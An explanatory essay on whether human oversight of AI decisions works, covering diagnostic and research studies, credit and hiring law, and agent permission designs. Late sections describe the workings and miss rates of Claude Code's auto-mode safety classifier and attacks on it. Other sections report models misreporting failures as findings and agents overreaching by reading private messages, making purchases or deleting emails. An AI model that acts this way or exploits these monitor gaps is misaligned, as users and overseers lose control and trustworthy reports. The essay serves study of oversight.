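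The simulation also leaves out much of what a physician does. Physicians have to examine real patients, who may forget a symptom or describe it badly. The journal's cases all have a definite and usually unusual diagnosis, so the test can't measure how often the AI would find a disease in someone with nothing seriously wrong. The study also did not establish whether patients would fare better, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out.

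Another *Science* study makes it harder to dismiss the result as a product of the simulation. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency department cases, according to *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) from epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. epocrates still advises treating such models as an aid until trials have followed patients treated with their help.

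Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will compare the system's recommendations with those of physicians. The study would again measure the two separately. To learn what review adds, the hospital would also need a group of cases in which physicians see the AI's recommendation and can overrule it.

Physicians do know things that AI misses. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models were more accurate than groups of either alone, because people and models make different errors that partly cancel out. But the researchers combined diagnoses that people and models had made separately. A physician who sees the AI's answer first may drift towards it, as the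 Greenfields analysts did, and the physician's and the AI's errors would then cancel out less.

### Reproducing published research

The best experimental evidence for human involvement comes from social science. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026). Each team received a published article with its data and code and had seven hours to reproduce selected results, find coding errors and propose further checks. A third of the teams worked without AI, a third used ChatGPT as they liked, and the rest had to let ChatGPT lead.

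| Result | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major coding errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor coding errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The 37% figure is weak evidence about current AI. The teams worked between February and November 2024, mainly with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in March 2023 and May 2024. ChatGPT ran its own analyses in Python, while the articles' code was in other languages. People in AI-led teams were not allowed to read the article, the data or the code, so they could do little when ChatGPT got stuck. Brodeur and colleagues call the result a lower bound.

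The difference between the other two groups may be more durable. Teams that could use ChatGPT freely found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could affect the article's claims) as teams without it. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.006 after adjustment). People may have searched less thoroughly when they had an assistant, but the human-only teams may also have tried harder because they knew what the experiment was about. The researchers did not gain from working with the AI, although they were much stronger than it and people in that position gained on average in Vaccaro's meta-analysis.

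People were also unreliable at this task. On average, the teams missed about 85% of the errors the organisers already knew about. The Greenfields trial suggested the opposite about the value of AI assistance, perhaps because its 2026 agent could run the whole analysis. However, only Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned who worked with AI.

### Work that falls short of a professional standard

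Tests also show that current models need people, at least for open-ended work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave leading models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as it would an employee's. In the October round, the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of their work if an employee had submitted it.

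A competent reviewer can catch mistakes that an AI system misses. For example, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer who knew the research could see that the setup had caused the failures, but one who checked only the arithmetic would have approved the finding.

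Newer models also fell short in November, when Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met Epoch's employee standard on any task. The six included OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to leave the final check to the model that did the task.

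These results show that someone has to finish the work, but not that a person should always approve each piece of it. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. In a similar test, the share of freelance projects that the best agent completed to a professional standard rose quickly, from 2.5% to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

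### Overseeing a biased system

Governments often expect human overseers to prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). They asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with an AI's recommendations. Some received them from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair.

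The professionals were as likely to follow the biased system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination when the system was biased. Decisions made with the fair system showed less gender bias, but the professionals' own prejudices still affected those decisions. In interviews afterwards, they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

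For an employer choosing between a fairer system and an additional reviewer, this evidence favours the fairer system. It also shows that a prejudiced reviewer can bring back bias that designers have removed, a harm that may not be visible in accuracy figures. However, the overseers had a hard task, because discrimination often shows only in totals like those in the loan clerk's monthly table.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of algorithms used by governments. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. For example, an agency can answer critics of a disputed risk score by promising that an official will review each case. The promise makes the score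 look safe, and if the score does harm, the official can take the blame.

Green would instead put the burden of proof on the agency. It would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, then provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and then submit both for public review and approval. Utah's prescription pilots partly meet this standard, since they count how often doctors disagree with the system before letting it act alone.

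His proposal is weakest on what happens while an agency gathers its evidence. The officials whom an algorithm would assist or replace also make errors and discriminate, and nobody asked them for evidence before they started. If an agency has to justify the algorithm but not the existing practice, the existing practice may go on harming people even if it is the worse of the two. The comparison should include unaided human decisions, as the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues did.

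### Reasons other than accuracy

Keeping a human in the decision may be worthwhile even if decisions get no better on average. There are different reasons for doing so, and each requires something different of the person.

| Reason for a human | What the person must be able to do | Does it take a person in every decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Understand the decision well enough to defend it, and refuse it without being punished | No, if someone with real power answers for the system |
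| Contestability | Look at the case afresh, hear new facts and reverse the decision in time | No, only in the decisions that people dispute |
| Dignity | Attend to the individual and respond to what they say | Yes, for the kinds of decision where it matters |
| Protection against rare or shared failures | Recognise that something is wrong without relying on the system, and stop it | No, but someone must keep watching |

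Making an executive responsible for a lending system may do more for accountability than having a clerk sign each loan, if the executive chose the system, knows its error rate and can withdraw it. The clerk is easier to blame, but a bank that punishes the clerk has little reason to fix the system.

Contestability, the ability of affected people to dispute a decision, fits well with automation. A bank could let the system handle every application and assign its staff to appeals, where someone has a complaint and perhaps new evidence. This works only if applicants learn why they were refused and can appeal easily. Few of Cigna's patients were expected to appeal, and when one did, a second company doctor repeated the refusal. The person who hears an appeal also needs some independence from whoever made the first decision.

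Improvements in AI weaken the argument from dignity less than the other arguments for keeping a human in the decision. Many people believe that nobody should lose their liberty, their livelihood or their life unless another human being has considered their case. On this view, a court that sentenced people by algorithm would wrong them even if its sentences were more consistent than a judge's. The human must actually consider the case, so spending twenty seconds confirming that a target is a man would not be enough. But if a machine would wrongly refuse a benefit to fewer sick people than a human official would, insisting on the official means that some sick people wrongly go without it. Someone might reasonably prefer a machine to decide on their parking permit and a judge to decide their custody dispute.

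When many organisations use the same model, they can all make the same mistake. If ten banks rely on a model that misreads the income of seasonal workers, all ten refuse the same people, who then have nowhere else to borrow. Human clerks also misjudge applicants, but usually not all in the same way. To preserve that variety, clerks have to form a view before seeing the model's output, or at least consult a source the model did not use.

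### A human who adds only delay

Defenders of full automation reply that if a reviewer does not make decisions more accurate, the organisation pays a salary and makes people wait in exchange for a benefit that may be only nominal. Suppose a doctor's review adds two days to each of 100,000 prescription renewals a year, and one patient in fifty runs out of tablets during the wait. The review then interrupts treatment for 2,000 patients. If the doctor would have approved every renewal anyway, those patients gained nothing from the review, and telling them that a human was accountable would be little comfort.

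The reply is persuasive against using a reviewer who meets none of the requirements in the table, and against having a capable reviewer check every decision when the reason for having one applies to only a few, as with appeals. It is less persuasive against keeping a reviewer in case of rare failures, because that reviewer may look useless, or even harmful, for years.

A bank can estimate whether such protection prevents more errors than it causes. Suppose its reviewers overturn more right decisions than wrong ones, adding two errors a day, or 500 over a year of 250 working days. Then a faulty update adds 98 errors a day. The reviewers notice after two days. Without them, the bank would find out from complaints after 20. The reviewers therefore prevent 18 × 98 = 1,764 errors, about as many as they cause in three and a half years. If such faults happen more than once every three and a half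 years, the reviewers reduce the total number of errors.

The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that the reviewers would notice the fault. It also assumes that the bank has no better safeguard. An automatic alarm for jumps in the refusal rate might catch the same fault within hours without overturning any right decisions. The bank would then need its reviewers only for faults that nobody had thought to set an alarm for.

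## What does the law require of the human?

European privacy law strictly limits systems that make decisions alone, but lifts those limits when a person genuinely takes part in the decision. Adding a clerk to a lending system can therefore change which laws the bank has to follow, even if the clerk doesn't improve the system's decisions. Because a bank can gain from employing a clerk who never corrects anything, regulators need a way to tell that clerk from one who really decides.

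### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to face certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". It covers decisions with legal effects, such as ending a benefit, or similarly serious effects, such as refusing an online loan application. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. People also have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

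These duties apply only if the decision is "solely" automated. Suppose a bank lets software refuse loans, then hires a clerk to click "confirm" on each refusal. The bank could argue that a person now takes part in every decision, although nothing has changed for the applicants.

In 2019, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) summarised its own guidance and that of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. Under this guidance, human reviewers must not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation. They need the authority and competence to go against it, and they must consider all the available data along with other factors. *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), from the legal blog Data Protection Report, reports that the ICO also thinks decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with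 a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. A bank whose clerks nearly always agree with its system is therefore not automatically in breach, but it needs evidence that they assessed the output before agreeing.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It also said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

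The dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the judges worked through the three conditions of Article 22:

1. There must be a decision. The Court read this term broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically.
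3. It must have legal or similarly significant effects. The German court had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", so the score significantly affected applicants.

The Court concluded that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the score plays "a determining role" in whether someone gets credit.

The Court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The bank could not explain the score either, because lenders generally do not know how the agency produced it. The Court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody objects. SCHUFA's scoring therefore had to fall under one of the exceptions. The German court doubted that German law provided one, since the relevant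 statute regulates the use of scores but not their creation.

The Court reasoned that the decisive step came before any clerk opened the file, and it did not examine whether the bank's staff had reviewed OQ's application properly. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* draws the same lesson for other industries: people may have been involved at the banks, but they followed the scores almost every time, and that was enough. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, notes that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. The case could have ended differently if there had been evidence that lenders often departed from the scores.

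### A recommendation that staff almost always follow

Suppose a bank builds its own software, which recommends "approve" or "refuse", and a clerk signs each decision. The three conditions seem to be met. A recommendation to refuse is at least as close to a decision as a score is, and the software produces it without human help. If the clerk almost always follows the recommendation, it also significantly affects the applicant. Article 22 would then cover the system even though a clerk signs afterwards.

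This conclusion is likely but not certain. The Court emphasised that its case involved three parties. The gap it feared is smaller when one bank both recommends and decides, because the bank can explain both steps. But a regulator could reach the same result by treating the clerk as a token reviewer.

The Court also gave no percentage for "almost all", and the overall rate of agreement is a poor guide. Suppose two banks each process 1,000 applications. In each, the software recommends 800 approvals and 200 refusals, and the clerks overrule it 60 times, so they agree with it 94% of the time. At the first bank, the clerks approve 60 people whom the software would have refused, so only 70% of the recommended refusals stand. At the second, they refuse 60 people whom the software would have approved, and every recommended refusal stands. The second bank is much closer to the facts in SCHUFA, because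 a recommended refusal there always means no loan.

Even a 100% agreement rate cannot show whether the clerks follow the software or reach the same conclusions independently. The Court's phrases "draws strongly" and "determining role" refer to influence, but "in almost all cases" describes only how often the score and the outcome match.

The EDPS gives an example from policing. In 2017, Durham Constabulary in England began using a tool called HART, which rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the rating. The EDPS uses the case to warn that advice can become a decision in practice, but it does not claim that the law treats such tools as automated decision-making.

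### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026).

The Act also now lets British organisations automate most significant decisions if they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the ICO describing this change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

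The Act does not define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, and a minister can make regulations on which cases qualify. The intelligence services face a much weaker test. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them, so the option of a veto might satisfy the test even if nobody ever uses it.

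For everyone else, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance issued in March, gives the details. The reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, consider the relevant data, and have the discretion and authority to change the outcome. The review must come before the decision takes effect. People who only designed the system do not count as reviewers, and neither does someone who looks at a case only after the customer complains. Organisations should keep a record of how the reviewer was involved. *AI and recruitment*, by the law firm Edwin Coe, said the final version was due later in 2026, and the ICO must then write a statutory code of practice.

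The draft applies this test to each decision separately, so spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on recruitment, takes the same approach. It reports evidence that hiring managers often ignored low-scoring candidates, although most of the employers believed their software only supported decisions because a manager looked at the scores and chose who went forward.

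In one of the ICO's case studies, software rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager studies the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of the red candidates as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. The same tool can therefore advise on one candidate and decide on another, depending on how closely the manager reviews each of them.

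Testing each decision protects the rejected candidate, but it fits poorly with effective oversight. A clerk who carefully studies only the most doubtful tenth of decisions may correct more errors than one who rushes through them all. Under the ICO's draft, a bank that reviews only that tenth has automated the other nine-tenths. Britain still allows this if the bank offers the safeguards. In the EU, the bank would also need one of the exceptions in Article 22, so it has a stronger reason there to have a clerk look at every file.

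Britain now openly allows automated decisions, so a company there gains less from having a token human reviewer. But protection then depends more on people contesting decisions, and Cigna expected few of its patients to do that.

### California and Colorado

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) first planned to regulate software that advises people as well as software that makes decisions. Its *Draft Text of Regulations* (2024) covered software whose output was "a key factor" in a person's decision, such as a score that a reviewer relied on. After broad criticism, noted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the agency narrowed the rules to software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

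Software now falls under the rules only if a business uses its output to make a decision "without human involvement". Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency wanted to focus on higher-risk uses and simplify compliance, and that it may revisit the definition.

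Like the ICO's criteria, this test covers both the reviewer's position and what the reviewer does. But it could produce a different result from SCHUFA. If a lender's clerk understands a credit score, analyses it with the rest of the file and can override it, California's rules don't cover the score, even if the clerk refuses almost everyone who scores badly.

The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the CPPA, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. From then on, they must tell people before using such technology, offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the result, and explain the outcome on request. There are exceptions, including for some hiring tools.

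Colorado's new law takes effect on the same day, but it also applies to AI that only advises, so a bank cannot escape it by adding a capable reviewer. The law covers technology that helps to "make, guide or assist" an important decision, as long as the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). Australia is also moving this way. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by its Privacy Act must disclose how they use programs that make or "substantially contribute to" significant decisions, according to Min in *The ADM moment*.

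The table applies these rules to the four loan arrangements, assuming that each law applies to the bank and its data. "Covered" means that the rules on automated decisions apply. Courts have not ruled on most of these situations.

| Arrangement | EU, Article 22 | UK | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring: the clerk reads the file and score, then decides | Covered if the score plays a determining role | Not covered if the clerk really weighs the file | Not covered if the clerk passes the three-part test | Covered if the score affects the result |
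| Approval: the clerk has 90 seconds per proposal | Probably covered if clerks almost always follow it | Covered where the clerk rubber-stamps | Covered unless the clerk analyses the proposal and other relevant information | Covered |
| Veto: the letter goes out unless the clerk stops it | Covered for letters the clerk does not review | Covered for letters the clerk does not review | Covered for letters the clerk does not review | Covered |
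| Totals: the clerk sees monthly figures | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

California went further for workers on 30 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947 (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision. No other US state bans sole reliance in this way, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Employers must also notify the worker and, if asked, describe the data behind the decision. The state's Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, citing the cost of compliance and possible penalties.

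According to *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026), by the human resources consultancy Employment Practices Solutions, the law takes effect on 1 July 2027 and requires the reviewer to use information from outside the system. This is a valuable addition because, if warehouse software flags a worker for low output, the manager must look beyond the software's dashboard and might learn from the maintenance log that the worker's machine had broken down. The word "corroborate" is less helpful, since a manager who looks for support for a dismissal will often find some.

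### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, whether or not they decide alone. These include AI that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act exempts listed uses that do not materially influence decisions, unless the system profiles people.

Article 14 describes what the system must enable its overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

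| The overseer must be able to | In the loan office |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies | The clerk knows that the software misjudges seasonal workers and can see a jump in refusals |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training or the screen itself reminds the clerk not to rely too much on recommendations |
| Interpret the output correctly | The clerk knows what a score of 31 means |
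| Disregard, override or reverse the output | The clerk can approve a loan that the software would refuse |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | The clerk can hold back the day's letters |

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and must identify measures for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.

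A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each person would wrongly confirm one false match in five and they judge independently, both will wrongly confirm only one in 25. If the second person just follows the first, the rate stays at one in five, so most of the protection depends on the two checks being separate. The EU or a member state may waive the rule by law if it considers two reviewers disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

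None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for listed uses were originally due to apply from August 2026.

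That amendment did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission separately proposed rewording the article so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The proposed wording still refers to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it would not settle what counts as a token reviewer.

### What the rules leave untested

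Suppose a provider sells a bank a system with clear explanations, a warning about automation bias and a working override. The bank appoints a trained clerk with full authority and gives her 300 proposals a day. Each company can argue that it has met its duties under the AI Act, yet the clerk may miss four errors in five. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets the share of errors she should catch, or expressly requires anyone to measure the share she does catch. A regulator's best argument against the bank might be that the "support" it must give her under Article 26 includes enough time to read the files.

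The duty on automation bias has the same weakness. The provider must enable overseers to remain aware of this bias, but Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not prevent it. The World Economic Forum essay similarly argues that the Act as a whole can guarantee that someone is able to intervene, but not that this person can tell when to intervene. It proposes that the law require a demonstrated ability to override the system.

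The British and Californian tests address the reviewer's conduct more directly, since they require a real assessment as well as authority. But a reviewer can assess a file sincerely and still be poor at finding errors. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) notes evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. A regulator inspecting such an organisation would mostly find job descriptions, training certificates and logs of clicks.

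Lawmakers have practical reasons for writing rules this way. A regulator can check a training certificate in minutes, but to measure an error rate, someone must establish the right answer for many cases, and some decisions have no single right answer. A small employer that dismisses two people a year has too few cases to produce meaningful statistics. It would be more reasonable to demand performance evidence only from organisations that make thousands of decisions.

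Regulators may not need new laws to ask for proof that humans are genuinely involved in decisions. The GDPR already makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply with its principles, as the CJEU recalled in SCHUFA. A bank that says its clerks are genuinely involved could reasonably have to prove it.

### Evidence a regulator could ask for

The simplest evidence is the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change. A rate of zero over 100,000 decisions deserves an explanation, but a required minimum would do harm. Suppose a bank's software makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of them wrong, and the clerks correct eight. Their override rate is 0.8%, and 12 errors remain. If a regulator required 5%, the clerks would have to change 42 more decisions. If those 42 were all correct, the bank would end up with 54 errors, compared with 20 if it had no clerks. The bank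 could also meet the target by having its software propose silly repayment dates for the clerks to fix, which would be harmless but useless.

Review times as short as Cigna's are hard to reconcile with careful review. Longer times prove little, because a clerk can leave a file open while doing something else, or check the wrong things. A regulator could use review times to identify impossible workloads, but should be careful about treating a five-minute average as proof of good oversight.

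A seeded-error test directly measures how often reviewers catch wrong recommendations. The organisation slips cases with known wrong recommendations into the reviewers' ordinary work, counts how many they catch, and removes the cases before they can affect anyone. It must also count the correct recommendations that reviewers overturn, or a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The test needs a fair number of cases, because if reviewers catch 16 of 20 seeded errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 56% to 94%.

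Companies could game this test too, most easily by choosing obvious errors. Success in the silent-defect experiment varied so much between defects that whoever picks the errors largely determines the result. A company could also warn its staff, test only its best reviewers, or seed so many errors during the inspection that everyone stays unusually alert. A regulator could limit this by choosing the errors itself, drawing on past complaints and successful appeals, and by spreading them thinly over several months.

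Seeded errors do not work for decisions without a clear right answer, such as whether an illness excuses a missed payment. A regulator could instead ask for a test with randomised recommendations, as in the Greenfields trial. If the clerks' decisions mostly change with the recommendation, the software plays the "determining role" that the Court described in SCHUFA. If the decisions mostly stay the same, the bank has good evidence that its clerks decide, even if they agree with the software in almost every real case.

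## Can oversight be designed so that it still works?

A bank can plant errors to find out whether its reviewers miss too much, but it has to change what it asks of them to fix the problem. Companies that build AI agents also have to decide what to ask of their users. They can ask the user about every action, let another AI model filter the actions, or have the user write rules in advance.

### Three ways to give permission

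In August 2026, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three designs:

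- Under approval of each action, 34 people allowed or denied all 18.
- Under automated review, an AI model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the 44 people in this group.
- Under standing rules, 35 people each chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

| Result | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
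|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Permission requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach requests that people approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, standing rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). The gap between standing rules and automated review was smaller and could be due to chance.

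The rules gave little protection because most of them left the decision to the participants when the agent wanted to act. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. The 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions in total. "Never" rules stopped 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. "Ask" rules sent the other 199 to the participants, who approved 133. Private information is the clearest example. No task required the agent to read any, so a "never" rule would not have interfered with the work, yet only 10 of the 35 participants chose it and 23 chose "ask".

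It is unclear why people with rules approved more of what they were asked about. The most cautious may have chosen "never" and so received fewer requests, but that would not explain why more overreach went ahead in the group as a whole. Participants felt equally in control under all three designs, so a designer could not have detected the problem from their impressions.

Some of the approved overreach may have been welcome, such as calling the airport to confirm the flight, which nearly everyone allowed. But people also approved 24 of the 56 overreach actions they had said beforehand the agent should never take. Nothing real was at stake, and the study took about 11 minutes, so people might guard their own bank records more carefully.

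The automated reviewer flagged all seven overreach actions, but people then approved nearly half of them. If it had blocked the actions it flagged instead of asking people to approve them, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the eleven necessary actions.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, a second AI model called the classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions without asking the user. Auto mode therefore keeps a check on the agent, unlike full auto-approve, which has none.

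Many actions never reach the classifier. The agent can read and search files freely, because that changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project, because the user can inspect and undo those edits later. The classifier reviews most of what remains, including commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they cannot sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It removes the results because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions. These omissions also make some actions harder to judge. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a particular job on a shared computer, the classifier cannot check whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

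The classifier works in two steps. A quick check, tuned to flag too much rather than too little, either passes the action or flags it. If the action is flagged, the model reviews the same information again, this time reasoning before it decides. It checks whether the user authorised the action; serving the user's goal is not enough. In one incident Anthropic logged, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The classifier would block this because the job might belong to someone else.

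Anthropic published these error rates:

| Test | Quick check alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreach missed (52 real actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed (1,000 invented attempts) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second step removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

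Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous. At these rates, the classifier would block about eight of the ten, along with 40 harmless ones. Most blocks would be mistakes, but minor ones, because the agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer way. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, the system stops the agent and consults the user. When no user is present, it ends the run.

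### Testing people against the classifier

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers doing coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers refused about 17% of requests early in a session but only about 5% after more than 50 requests, according to 量子位's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, a Chinese report on Claude Code's switch to auto mode by default. It adds that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode let through.

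These figures also show that a tired human adds little as a second check. Auto mode alone stopped 937 commands, and adding the testers would have raised that to 943. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of the 116 that it missed. Perhaps the missed commands looked less dangerous to both. If so, an organisation cannot estimate the combined safety of two checks by multiplying their miss rates.

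The testers were working on someone else's code and knew that nothing of theirs could break, so 13.6% may understate how well people protect their own projects. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better. It has some evidence from real use, from sessions in May and June 2026 that its security systems had flagged. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had clearly asked for the action. 量子位 reports that serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who approve actions manually may do riskier work.

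*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, also tested the classifier by attacking it and found that a strengthened version still missed 7% of a set of new attacks.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, replacing approval of each action. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes a similar option in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which can hand final approval of actions at the edge of its permissions to a separate reviewer agent.

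### What is left for the person

A user in auto mode no longer approves most actions but still decides what to authorise. The classifier treats whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised, so the wording of the request matters more than before. For example, the classifier treats "Can we fix this?" as a question rather than an instruction. Users or their employers can also specify which outside services to trust, what to block and which exceptions to allow.

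People seem to take larger decisions more seriously. Claude Code users refused 3% of individual permission requests but rejected 39% of Claude's plans for whole jobs. Some of those rejections may have been requests for small changes, but they still suggest that users read the plans.

Osmani (2026), in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, recommends putting human effort into the requirements at the start and into checking the evidence at the end. His sample instructions forbid the agent to change billing or login code, alter existing test conditions or merge its own work. Unlike most of the rules in Yan's experiment, these decide in advance what the agent may do. But an agent may not follow its instructions. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting" and then could not stop it deleting her emails. Osmani notes that the project's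 settings can enforce the ban on merging even if the agent ignores the instruction.

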